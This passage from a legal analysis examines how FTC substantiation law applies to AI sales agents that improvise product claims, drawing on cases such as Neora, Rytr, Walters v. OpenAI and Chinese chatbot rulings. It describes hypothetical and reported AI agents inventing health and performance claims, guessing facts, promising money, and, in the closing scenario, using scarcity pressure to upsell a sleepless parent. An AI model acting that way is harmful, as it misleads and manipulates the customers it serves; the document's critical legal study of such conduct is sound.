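- **File reading:** the agent may choose its own words, but every objective claim must follow from evidence already in the substantiation file.
- **System reading:** the seller needs evidence, gathered before it releases the agent, that the agent rarely goes beyond the file.
- **Later-evidence reading:** the seller must produce support when someone asks for it, even if it gathers that support after the conversation.

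The table applies each reading to the agent's four claims. It covers only the charge that the company lacked a reasonable basis, and the FTC could separately charge that a claim is false.

| Claim | Script | File | System | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed 95% of smoke particles in 30 minutes in a 20 m² room | Lawful if approved | Lawful | Lawful if the agent tested well | Lawful |
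| Works as well in a 40 m² room | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful as a rare lapse | Unlawful, since a new test would probably show about 78% |
| "Studies show" it is the best purifier | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful as a rare lapse | Lawful only if such studies turn up |
| Should help a child's asthma | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful as a rare lapse | Lawful only if clinical evidence turns up |

The script reading best fits the words "possess and rely upon". An employee reads the test report, approves a sentence about 20 m² rooms and adds it to a library from which the agent picks. The company relied on the report when the employee approved the sentence, as it would have with a leaflet. But the 1984 statement does not require anyone to approve wording, and a company can hold evidence for a claim without having approved every way of phrasing it.

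Approved wording can also mislead. Many parents who ask whether the purifier will help with asthma would take the approved sentence about smoke particles as a yes. FTC staff advise in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* that an advertiser must be able to support each reasonable interpretation of an advertisement, including those it did not intend. In a chat, the customer's question helps determine which interpretations are reasonable, and the employee who approved the sentence never saw that question.

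The file reading allows the agent to write, "In a room of about 215 square feet, it took out 19 of every 20 smoke particles in half an hour." Nobody approved that sentence, but it makes the same claim as the test report in different units. The 1984 statement supports this reading, because it applies to claims "however conveyed". The FTC accepted that firms are unlikely to hold evidence for implied claims they do not believe an advertisement makes, but it still expects them to recognise the reasonable interpretations and have evidence for those in advance. Sellers have therefore long needed evidence for claims that nobody wrote down. This was easier with a fixed advertisement, because a lawyer could study one text and list what people might take from it.

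Whether the file supports a claim depends on what counts as following from it. Suppose the agent calculates, and tells a customer, that the purifier would need about an hour to remove 95% of the particles in a 40 m² room. That matches the earlier calculation, but only on assumptions such as evenly mixed air, which the agent's answer leaves out and the test report may not mention. The claim is unsupported on a strict version of the file reading, but supported on a looser one if an expert in air cleaning would accept the calculation. The company can avoid the argument by having an engineer write the calculation and its limits into the file before the agent uses it.

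Reliance is less straightforward here than with a script. The agent retrieves the passage and composes its answer from it, so the company relies on the report only through a system it built for that purpose. Calling this reliance seems fair, but the 1984 statement does not explain what reliance means when software reads the report.

The system reading departs furthest from the text. The company possesses its test results and relies on them when it decides to release the agent, so in a sense it meets the requirements to possess and rely on a reasonable basis. But the results are evidence about the agent, while the FTC wrote of assertions "about the item or service advertised". A supporter can reply that the agent's good record is a reason to believe each new statement, much as a shop might trust an experienced engineer's answer without seeing the underlying data. In *Pfizer* the FTC accepted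 that the informed judgment of experts might sometimes be enough.

The record would have to be very good. If an agent makes an unsupported claim in a fraction *p* of its conversations, the chance of finding none in *n* independent test conversations is

chance of a clean test = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If testing turns up no unsupported claims, a deployer needs about 3/*p* test conversations to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*. In *Standard Distributors*, the encyclopedia case, witnesses described roughly one false sales pitch for every 5,000 sets sold, and the company lost. The true rate was probably higher, because the FTC's witnesses can't have included every misled householder. To show a rate below one in 5,000, a deployer would need about 15,000 test conversations with no unsupported claims. At a rate of one in 5,000, an agent that held 500,000 conversations a year would still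 make unsupported claims to about 100 customers.

An average accuracy rate also doesn't show which claims are wrong. An agent could have an excellent overall record because it correctly answers thousands of questions about filters and delivery, yet invent something every time a parent mentions asthma. Health claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence, and testing a chatbot provides no evidence about a product's effect on asthma. If the system reading were the only test, the accurate 95% claim would also be unsubstantiated when an untested agent made it, even though the company had the report. The reading makes more sense as an excuse for occasional errors by a seller that already keeps a proper substantiation file.

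The later-evidence reading conflicts with the 1984 statement, in which the FTC wrote that it would not postpone action while firms create evidence to prove their claims. The agency requests evidence through private letters and, if necessary, formal demands, and those requests concern what the firm already had. A company that first hears of the rule from such a letter may still find the later-evidence reading plausible. Some foreign rules come closer to that reading.

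### Improvised claims that turn out to be true

Suppose the agent correctly tells a customer that the purifier uses 35 watts. If the agent took the figure from a measurement in the file, the claim is lawful under any of the readings, provided the seller has also met that reading's requirements, if any, to approve the wording or test the agent. The case is harder if the agent guessed.

In one version, the company's engineers had measured 35 watts but never gave the agent their report, so the company possessed the evidence but arguably did not rely on it. A relevant example appears in the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency applies the law to influencers and other endorsers (*§ 255.1 General considerations*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online copy of federal regulations). An advertiser asks an influencer to review a body lotion. The advertiser sends no material about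 skin conditions, and the influencer does not ask for any. The influencer believes the lotion cleared up their own eczema and announces, "This lotion cures eczema."

The influencer is liable for having no reasonable basis. The advertiser is liable "if" it lacked adequate substantiation, whether or not the influencer is also liable. An older version of the example, which LegalFix reproduces, featured a blogger and stated without that condition that the advertiser was subject to liability for misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through the endorsement. The newer wording implies that an advertiser would not be liable if it had sound clinical trials in its files, even though the person who made the claim knew nothing about them. This is a lot to infer from one word in an example, and the Guides do not have the force of law.

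The purifier company could cite the influencer example in its favour, but the comparison is imperfect. The influencer is still responsible for speaking without a basis. When an AI sales agent guesses, there is no other person to hold responsible, and if the agent's words are the company's own, the company itself has guessed.

In another version, nobody at the company had measured anything, and a test after the conversation gives 35 watts. That test comes too late to cure the violation. Later evidence can help more if the seller already had some support, because it may show that apparent gaps in that support had "no practical significance". If the company already held an engineer's calculation for 40 m² rooms and a later test in such a room confirms it, the test helps show that the calculation was adequate.

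The system reading is most persuasive when an agent guesses correctly. An agent that guesses right about a purifier's power consumption will guess wrong about something else, because both answers come from the same habit of filling gaps. The correct guess matters because it reveals that habit. Condemning the company may still seem harsh, since it told the customer the truth and the customer, who got a purifier that uses 35 watts, lost nothing. A deployer that finds a correct guess in its logs should treat it as a near miss, and either add the evidence to the file or stop the agent from answering such questions.

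### How regulators judge supervision

The Endorsement Guides also describe how an advertiser should supervise people whose words it does not write. The advertiser should guide its endorsers on being truthful, monitor what they say, and act to remedy failures and prevent new ones. The FTC added that these measures should make deceptive claims rarer and reduce the advertiser's chances of facing enforcement action, but that they are "not a safe harbor", so an advertiser that supervised well can still have broken the law.

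For an AI sales agent, guidance would consist of instructions, training and a good substantiation file. Monitoring means reading transcripts. Remedial action means correcting the agent and writing to the customers it misinformed, since the deployer usually knows who bought what. The Guides also require an advertiser using an expert or celebrity endorsement to have good reason to believe that the endorser still holds the view, which can mean checking again after a material change to the product. A deployer should likewise repeat its tests when the purifier changes or the vendor updates the model.

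The Guides apply to AI sales agents only by analogy. In its answers to common questions about the Guides, the FTC defines an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to attribute to someone other than the advertiser. A customer who types a question into the purifier company's website expects the company's answer. The company also has far more control over its agent than an advertiser has over an influencer, so there is less reason to be lenient with the company.

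Self-regulators have extended a brand's duty to correct claims to include those made by people it did not hire. Mondaq describes a dispute over a TikTok video in which an influencer called Huda's setting spray "the strongest setting spray ever" and compared it with a rival's product. Huda said it had no contract with the influencer and had not paid for the post. The National Advertising Division, which hears complaints between US advertisers, still held that Huda was responsible for trying to get the post taken down.

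The court decision most favourable to the second view is *FTC v. Neora*, decided in 2023 by a federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Neora sells supplements and skin creams through independent distributors. The FTC alleged that Neora was a pyramid scheme and that the company and its distributors had made deceptive claims about earnings and health. According to HBW Insight's *‘Aspire To Abide By’ Advertising Laws Crucial For Direct Seller’s Defense*, one of the health claims was that a supplement could prevent or treat Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The court's *Final Judgment* (2023) ordered that the FTC "take nothing".

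Judge Barbara Lynn held that the FTC had not proved that Neora's distributors were its agents. She did not hold that a good compliance programme excuses a company for what its agents say. The FTC had argued that the distributors were agents as a matter of law, but she treated the question as one of fact. Neora approved and disciplined its distributors and restricted them to approved marketing materials, but it could not control whether, how or when they worked. The FTC also argued that Neora presented the distributors to the public as its sales force. According to JD Supra, the court rejected this argument because it rested on what the FTC's lawyers said rather than on evidence in the record.

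The judge added that the FTC would probably have fared no better if the distributors had been agents. Winston & Strawn's *Neora Part II* (2023) reports her view that the company's training, monitoring and enforcement undermined the case for holding it liable even then. She noted that the FTC had itself, in its guidance, called it "unrealistic" for a direct seller to know about every statement its distributors make, and that the agency had not identified specific defects in Neora's programme. She also credited Neora's handling of two conferences in 2015, where the developers of the supplement's active ingredient made improper medical claims on stage. Neora had told them beforehand not to make such claims, and afterwards it corrected the message and kept them from presenting live at its events again.

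Neora's compliance program mattered most to the remedy. The court had dismissed the FTC's claim for money in 2021, according to Natural Products Insider's *Judge keeps alive FTC pyramid scheme lawsuit*, so the FTC was seeking only an injunction covering future conduct. According to Kelley Drye's *Neora Prevails In Landmark Decision For Direct Selling Industry*, the judge thought the company's "robust and reasonable compliance program" was already achieving everything an injunction would. She also found much of the evidence of past violations stale.

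*Neora* is unlikely to help a deployer much. The Second Circuit held in *Standard Distributors* that unsuccessful precautions were no defence, and a trial court in Texas cannot overrule it. Neora won mainly because it lacked control over its distributors, and Winston & Strawn advised other direct sellers to give up such control where they could. The purifier company cannot follow that advice, because it decides when its agent works, which products the agent sells and what the agent may say, and it can switch the agent off. The company also cannot claim that knowing what the agent told customers is unrealistic, since it can keep a transcript of every conversation.

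Securities regulation offers a more systematic comparison. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, classifies written messages to retail investors by how many people receive them. A message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor must generally approve it before use. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may review under more flexible procedures, even after sending it. Both must be fair and balanced, and neither may contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

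Chatbot messages are hard to classify under this scheme. InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* (2024) reported FINRA's guidance that they could fall into either category, or into a third one for institutional investors, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that a single exchange is probably correspondence, while a standard answer that goes to more than 25 retail investors in a month is probably a retail communication. An improvised answer could therefore start as correspondence and become a retail communication as the chatbot repeats it. If the purifier agent worked under these rules and told 26 customers in a month that the device suits a 40 m² room, the company might learn only afterward that the answer had needed approval.

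In July 2026 FINRA proposed, in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), to replace the general requirement that firms approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories need prior approval. For the other categories, it would have to train its staff, monitor what goes out, follow up on problems and keep evidence that it had done so. One reason for the change is the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026.

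The proposal lists factors that firms should consider, including whether a message promotes a product, contains rankings or comparisons, or appears tailored to an individual. By these standards, a claim that studies rank the purifier first and an answer to a parent about asthma would both need close control, while a restatement of the 95% result would need less.

FINRA's figures also show that a qualified person's approval often fails to make a message compliant. Firms must have a supervisor approve a communication before they file it with FINRA. In 2023–2025, FINRA staff still found fault with 24% of the 4,501 communications filed before first use and 10% of the 172,898 filed after first use. They found fault with about 69% of filings from firms in their first year. These rates cover more than unsupported claims, because a communication can also fail FINRA's review for other reasons, such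 as a lack of balance.

The proposal would loosen the approval requirement and replace some specific disclosure rules for recommendations with general standards. But every message would still have to be fair, balanced and not misleading, and firms would remain fully responsible for that. A brokerage that followed its procedures perfectly would still break the rules if its chatbot made a misleading claim. The comparison therefore supports supervising the system instead of approving each sentence, but not the further idea that good supervision makes an unsupported sentence lawful.

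### Objective standards for agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), offers the most developed theoretical support for judging the system. They note that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. Current AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape such rules by communicating through software. Drawing on other areas of law, they propose that courts either presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ignore intention and compare its conduct with an objective standard such as reasonable care. In either case, the people and companies that design and use the system are responsible.

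Ayres and Balkin also argue that this would be fair because a language model has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind because people who fear liability may keep quiet even when they have something lawful and valuable to say, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats. A deployer might respond to that fear and could withdraw an agent that was useful to customers. But commercial claims have never had the protection that *Counterman* gave to personal speech, and the reasonable-basis rule already applies without proof of intent.

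The proposal to presume intention could still help the FTC. If the foreseeable meaning of an agent's words were attributed to the company, the FTC could presume that an improvised implied claim matters to customers, as it does when a seller implies something deliberately. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) focuses instead on the AI system's conduct. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person, and it cites experiments in which autonomous agents pursued goals persistently and developed strategies.

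Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation shows what reasonable care might involve. They compare a model that falsely accuses people of crimes to a defectively designed product. They would require its designers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, keep updating the system and warn users of unusual risks. A warning alone would not excuse a careless design. Most of these duties would also suit a sales agent.

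Ayres and Balkin's proposal on copyright comes closest to this view. They think the courts' usual method of comparing one allegedly infringing work with one original makes little sense for a program that can produce endless new works. They would instead ask whether the company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of copying and, if it had, treat its practices as fair use. They cite a 2023 Senate bill with a similar structure, which would have removed the need to prove intent in some securities cases involving AI but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

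Ayres and Balkin's general principle limits how far the same solution can apply to an endless supply of product claims. They argue that nobody should owe less care because they used software where they could have used a person, and that where the law holds humans to strict liability, it should do the same for AI. *Standard Distributors* gives employers of human salespeople no defence for careful training, so allowing that defence only to companies that use software would violate the principle. The harms also differ, because copying by AI mainly threatens the incentives of creators in general, whereas an unsupported claim about asthma can mislead one identifiable parent into buying something that does not work.

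### Carelessness and the customer's remedy

Suppose the purifier company has tested its agent thoroughly, and the agent still tells that parent that the device should help. The parent buys it, and the child gets no better. Under the system reading, the company had a reasonable basis and did not violate the rule. This reading turns a rule about claims into a rule about negligence, and it shifts the risk that *Pfizer* placed on manufacturers back to the customer.

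A supporter can answer that the reasonable-basis rule has always depended partly on whether the seller acted reasonably. A seller that holds good evidence for a claim complies even if the claim later proves wrong. The customer is still protected by the separate charge that the claim was false, which does not depend on carelessness and would not change under the system reading. That charge covers the buyer with a 40 m² living room, because the FTC could show by calculation or a test that the purifier does not work as well there.

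The answer is weaker for the parent. The FTC would struggle to prove that the purifier could not help any asthmatic child, and a charge of missing evidence is most useful for claims like this. If good testing is a defense to that charge, the careful company may face no charge.

A finding against the company would not necessarily get the parent's money back, however. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management* the FTC has been unable to obtain refunds through the route it had used most, which produced the $17.8 million judgment against Stefanchik. The FTC can still obtain money for violations of court orders and some FTC rules, as it did in a Ninth Circuit decision of November 2025. Harris, Noland and colleagues (2026), in *James D. Noland, Jr., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, have asked the Supreme Court to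 review that decision. The Ninth Circuit upheld a sanction of $7,306,873.14 because three of them had violated an earlier court order against pyramid schemes, but only $6,829 for breaking an FTC rule on late deliveries. A purifier company whose agent makes an unsupported claim for the first time has probably broken neither an order nor a rule of that kind, so the usual result would be an order to stop.

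The parent's own legal options are more promising in theory. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) describes a system in which the main deterrents to deception are private claims for fraud and breach of contract, along with a seller's concern for its reputation. State laws against deceptive practices also apply. Fraud would be hard to prove when nobody intended the statement, but a factual promise about a product can become a binding warranty regardless of the seller's intent. Even so, these options may not be enough, because few parents would go to court over the price of an air purifier. Dickinson notes that litigation often costs too much to give consumers efficient redress, which is partly why public enforcement is useful.

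Supporters of the second view could answer the objection better by requiring refunds as part of good supervision. A company that finds the asthma claim in its transcripts can search for every conversation in which the agent made it, tell those customers that it has no evidence for the claim, and offer them their money back.

Defenders of the system reading could also give it up for health and safety claims. The FTC already demands stronger evidence where a false claim could do more harm, and a seller can restrict its agent to approved wording on those subjects while letting it speak freely about others. The system reading would then excuse only rare lapses on ordinary matters such as power consumption or noise, where a misled customer usually loses no more than the price of the device, which the company can refund.

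## Third view: liability for AI errors should be limited

Supporters of limited liability argue that a company liable for every error will withdraw a useful AI system or make it too cautious to help anyone. They add that customers already know AI can be wrong, and that a visible warning changes what a reasonable person believes.

Supporters of this view are right that liability for every error could make sales agents less useful. Suppose a customer asks the purifier agent whether the device is quiet enough for a bedroom. If any wrong answer could bring a letter from the FTC, the company might restrict the agent to prices and delivery dates, and the customer would lose an answer that is usually right. Nobody would record that loss, while a false answer would appear in a transcript.

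### The Rytr case

Two FTC commissioners argued for restraint when they objected to an action against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The assistant drafts emails, product descriptions, song lyrics and about 40 other kinds of text. In April 2021 Rytr added a tool for writing testimonials and reviews. A subscriber entered keywords or a product title, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts.

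According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the drafts "would almost certainly be false" for the people who posted them, because they included details that the subscriber had never supplied. The complaint counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 who had each generated more than 1,000. The agency alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public, and that selling a service with little or no legitimate use was an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and the order, final on 16 December 2024, banned it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

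Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak each wrote a dissent and joined the other's. On the deception charge, Ferguson wrote that Rytr had told consumers nothing and that the complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr's tool had generated. He argued that customers could use the tool, like a pencil or a word processor, to draft either honest or false reviews. He cited the Supreme Court's decision that Sony's Betamax video recorder did not violate copyright law because it was capable of substantial lawful uses. He accepted that the case might have been sound if the tool had no legitimate use, but he found no facts in the complaint to show this.

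A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Holyoak thought the FTC had assumed the injury and ignored the benefits when it charged unfairness. In her view, even an inaccurate draft could be useful. A draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more since they started using it. She also warned that companies study FTC settlements and change their behaviour in response, even when a court would probably reject the legal theory.

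In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent, and reported a vote of 2–0. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to deception or unfairness. An order that corrected no violation gave consumers no benefit, so any burden it placed on AI innovation was undue.

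This reasoning follows the two dissents closely, and Ferguson, by then the chairman, cast one of the two votes. No court examined the theory when the FTC adopted or dropped it, so a later Commission could revive it. Fake reviews remain illegal. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that about half an hour after announcing its decision, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its consumer review rule.

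### When a vendor supplies the means of deception

The theory that the FTC used against Rytr goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922). A clothing company had falsely labelled its goods as wool, and argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops that bought them knew the truth. The Supreme Court held the company responsible anyway, since it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. In its 2025 order, the FTC listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable on this theory:

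- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers;
- it provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the person it supplies will use the product to break Section 5.

The vendor of an AI sales agent could fall into any of them. It might write the claim itself, by giving every purifier seller a ready-made instruction to describe the product as "clinically proven" to relieve asthma. It might sell an agent whose only purpose is to pose as a satisfied customer. Or it might host the conversations, learn that one deployer has told its agent to promise asthma relief, and keep supplying the service. Ferguson's example of this third kind was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker knew that a company licensed to use its trademark was misleading buyers about who made the clocks, and did nothing to stop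 it.

Improvised claims fit the third situation poorly, because often nobody has decided to deceive anyone. Every vendor knows that language models make mistakes, but the FTC's wording refers to what the vendor knows about a particular customer's use of the product, so general awareness of an error rate is probably not enough. Under an older, looser FTC formula, which Ferguson also quoted, the originator of a misleading representation is liable if it has "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". It is unclear whether a vendor originates a sentence that its model composes for someone else's customer.

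A knowledge requirement can also discourage vendors from checking what their agents say. A vendor can plead ignorance if it never reads the transcripts, but if it reads them, it will find unsupported claims and may become liable for continuing to supply the agent. The words "reason to know" reduce this problem only if regulators treat vendors that don't check as having had reason to know.

One of the dissenters' arguments is weaker for sales agents than it was for Rytr. Holyoak stressed that Rytr's users decided whether to revise or post a draft, but a sales agent sends its draft straight to the customer before anyone can correct it. The comparison with pencils also fits a specialised vendor less well. Javo's developers trained their model on replies that preceded bookings and purchases, so they have more influence over what customers hear than a maker of word processors has over a letter.

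A Chinese court has been stricter with companies that provide AI writing tools. The OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a Hangzhou case against two companies whose tools produced fake recommendations for posting on a social media platform. The court found unfair competition and ordered the companies to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan in damages. The platform was a victim because the fake posts damaged what it offered its users.

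### Why the deployer is in a different position

Rytr's best defence was that it had made no representation to consumers. The purifier company cannot use that defence, because its agent speaks to customers on its website about a product it sells. The knowledge requirement exists to protect suppliers from liability for what strangers do with their products, but here the company is conducting its own sales conversations.

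The dissenters did not ask for leniency towards businesses that mislead their own customers. Ferguson wrote that when people use AI to lie, the law should punish them "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". His 2026 remarks about businesses that blame their agents were consistent with this. The 2025 order also included a promise to hold accountable those who use AI to break the law.

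A deployer might still cite the passage in Ferguson's dissent where he wrote that a company is liable for its affiliates' deception only if it actually knows of the deception and either takes part in it or has authority to stop it. He relied on *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), but LeadClick ran a network of marketers who advertised other companies' products, so it stood between the seller and the public, as a vendor does. *Standard Distributors*, the encyclopedia case, is the closer precedent for sellers.

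The argument about deterrence is also weaker for deployers than for vendors. A company that offers a general chatbot cannot predict what people will ask, so it could avoid liability for every error only by closing the service. The purifier company sells a few devices and can guess most of the questions. It can have the agent decline to discuss illness and still answer questions about noise, filters and room size. Liability would lead the agent to answer somewhat fewer questions, which is a drawback, but the company could still run it.

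### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling on AI warnings came from a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real complaint contained no such accusation. Within about 90 minutes, Riehl found that the summary was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

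Riehl had seen several warnings. OpenAI told the court that a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Its terms of use required users to verify what they published, and a message at login warned that the system was not intended to give advice. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters replied that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people reasonably expect one to produce facts. He argued that a jury should at least consider the point.

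Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, on three independent grounds. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains, a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction and had read the warnings, would not have believed the output without checking it. She also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor the "actual malice" that public figures must prove. Finally, she held that he could not recover damages because he had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

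On fault, Cason came close to adopting the deterrence argument. Walters had said that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Cason answered that finding negligence on that basis would amount to strict liability, and that a developer could not then operate a large language model at all, "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

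Two of the three grounds do not apply in an FTC deception case, because the agency does not have to prove fault or harm. The third, on what a reasonable reader would believe, could help the purifier company, but it depended heavily on who the reader was. Riehl knew the organisation and its people, had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, and could check the summary against the lawsuit. A parent who asks about asthma usually has no such experience and cannot check the answer.

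The speaker's position also matters. ChatGPT was summarising a document about people OpenAI had no connection to, whereas the purifier company is talking about its own device. Customers expect the company to understand the device better than they do, so they would reasonably give its answer more weight than a general chatbot's answer to the same question.

Goldman thought the suit in *Walters v OpenAI* was so weak that it offered only limited lessons, though he observed that if such warnings are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving warnings the same weight as AI becomes more accurate and more trusted. Her point applies directly to sales agents, because a customer who has received fifty correct answers in a row has good reason to believe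 the next one, despite the warning beneath it.

A German court has refused to treat public awareness of AI errors as a defence. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google argued users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges answered that each summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The ruling does not establish whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome, and Google said it would appeal.

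### The Hangzhou ruling

China's first judgment on a chatbot's invented statements also favoured the company. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, says that in June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he supplied the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

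The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Some accounts date the ruling to January 2026, when the Chinese press reported it, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) traces it to the court's announcement on 29 December 2025.

The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an intention of its own. Ordinary social and commercial expectations gave the user no grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. And the company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot wrote.

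The user also claimed that the wrong information had harmed him. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and use the accuracy measures that are standard in its industry. This company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval to ground its answers. The user had also produced no evidence of a loss. Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the court, defended the fault standard in the same newspaper, warning that strict liability at an early stage of the technology could have a "chilling effect" on innovation.

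Several of these reasons would be weaker for a seller's own agent. The court said that a general chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard, and that its provider cannot foresee or control what it will write. A sales agent has a specific use, and the seller can check its answers against a substantiation file. A shopper has better grounds to rely on a refund offer from a store's agent than the student had to rely on a chatbot that offered him a large sum in a dispute about a campus. According to CTILS, the court expected more from services in fields such as healthcare. A purifier agent is in such a field when it discusses asthma. In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the lawyer Liang concludes from this and other Chinese rulings that greater control and commercial benefit bring a higher duty.

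The ruling also concerned one person's claim for compensation, and did not decide what a regulator could order under advertising law.

Some Chinese scholars who favour leniency would withdraw it when a company encourages unwarranted trust in its system. *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (张, 2026) describes a diner in Zhenjiang whose AI app confirmed a restaurant reservation and told him what to say on arrival. The restaurant did not take bookings through the app, and the app could not make one. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, supported safe harbours for experimental technology but said that a platform could not blame "hallucination" if it had neglected its duties or induced unreasonable reliance. A seller that introduces its agent as a "product expert" would struggle to claim her safe harbour.

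### Whether a general warning cures a specific claim

Many deployers print "AI can make mistakes" beneath the chat window. The FTC maintains that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices". *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about discrimination in lending, quotes this line and briefly applies it to chatbots. It says that it is unclear whether such notices protect a company, but that they are unlikely to help where a business has deployed an agent to give advice and has led people to rely on it.

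Their main example is *FTC v. FleetCor* (2022), in which a federal court held that tiny print did not correct the net impression of advertisements promising fuel savings. A deployer can avoid that problem by printing its notice in large type under every answer. The more serious difficulty is that the notice does not contradict the statement that the purifier should help a child's asthma, so a parent can believe both.

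The notice also does not distinguish between subjects. If the agent is reliable on filters and delivery but gets half of its health answers wrong, the notice is accurate about the agent as a whole but seriously misleading about the answer that matters to the parent.

The notice also appears under the supported claim about 95% of smoke particles, which the company wants customers to believe. If the notice stopped reasonable people from relying on the asthma claim, it would stop them from relying on the smoke claim too, and the agent would be useless for selling. A deployer that keeps the agent because its answers persuade people would struggle to argue that no reasonable person believes them.

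Experiments could measure how much a notice reduces reliance; the evidence in *Walters* concerned one experienced journalist. A useful test would show the asthma answer to two random groups of shoppers, one with the notice and one without, and ask each group what the purifier does for asthma. If 60% believed in the benefit without the notice and 45% believed in it with the notice, the notice would have had a real effect, but nearly half of the shoppers who saw it would still be misled. For the FTC's purposes, the share who remain misled matters more than the size of the reduction.

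Warnings might do more to counter the implied message that the seller has evidence. Unlike "AI can make mistakes," the warning "We have not checked this answer" directly addresses that message. If customers understood it, the FTC might have to rely instead on unfairness, the original ground of *Pfizer*. A warning can matter to an unfairness claim too, because the agency must now show that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. A customer who doubts the agent's noise figure can check the specification or return a device that is too loud. But the parent cannot run a clinical trial, and may wait weeks before concluding that the purifier has made no difference.

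A useful warning for the asthma question has to be about asthma. "We have no evidence that this purifier helps with asthma" would correct the false impression, but beneath a contradictory answer it would leave the parent guessing which to believe. The agent should give that sentence as its answer. The booking app in Zhenjiang changed in this way after the press reported the failed reservation. It told a reporter who tried it again that it could not make a booking directly but could explain how to make one.

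## Fourth view: substantiation does not reach the main harm

Suppose the purifier company also sells a smaller device for $120 and has a test in which that device removed 95% of smoke particles from a 10 m² room in 30 minutes. The larger purifier costs $300. At two in the morning, a father tells the company's AI sales agent that wildfire smoke has reached his town, that he hasn't slept for two nights, and that he wants clean air in a 10 m² nursery. The agent recommends the larger purifier and quotes its test result correctly. It adds, truthfully, that only three are left and that an order within the hour will arrive the next day. It never mentions the smaller device, and the father pays $180 more than he needed to.

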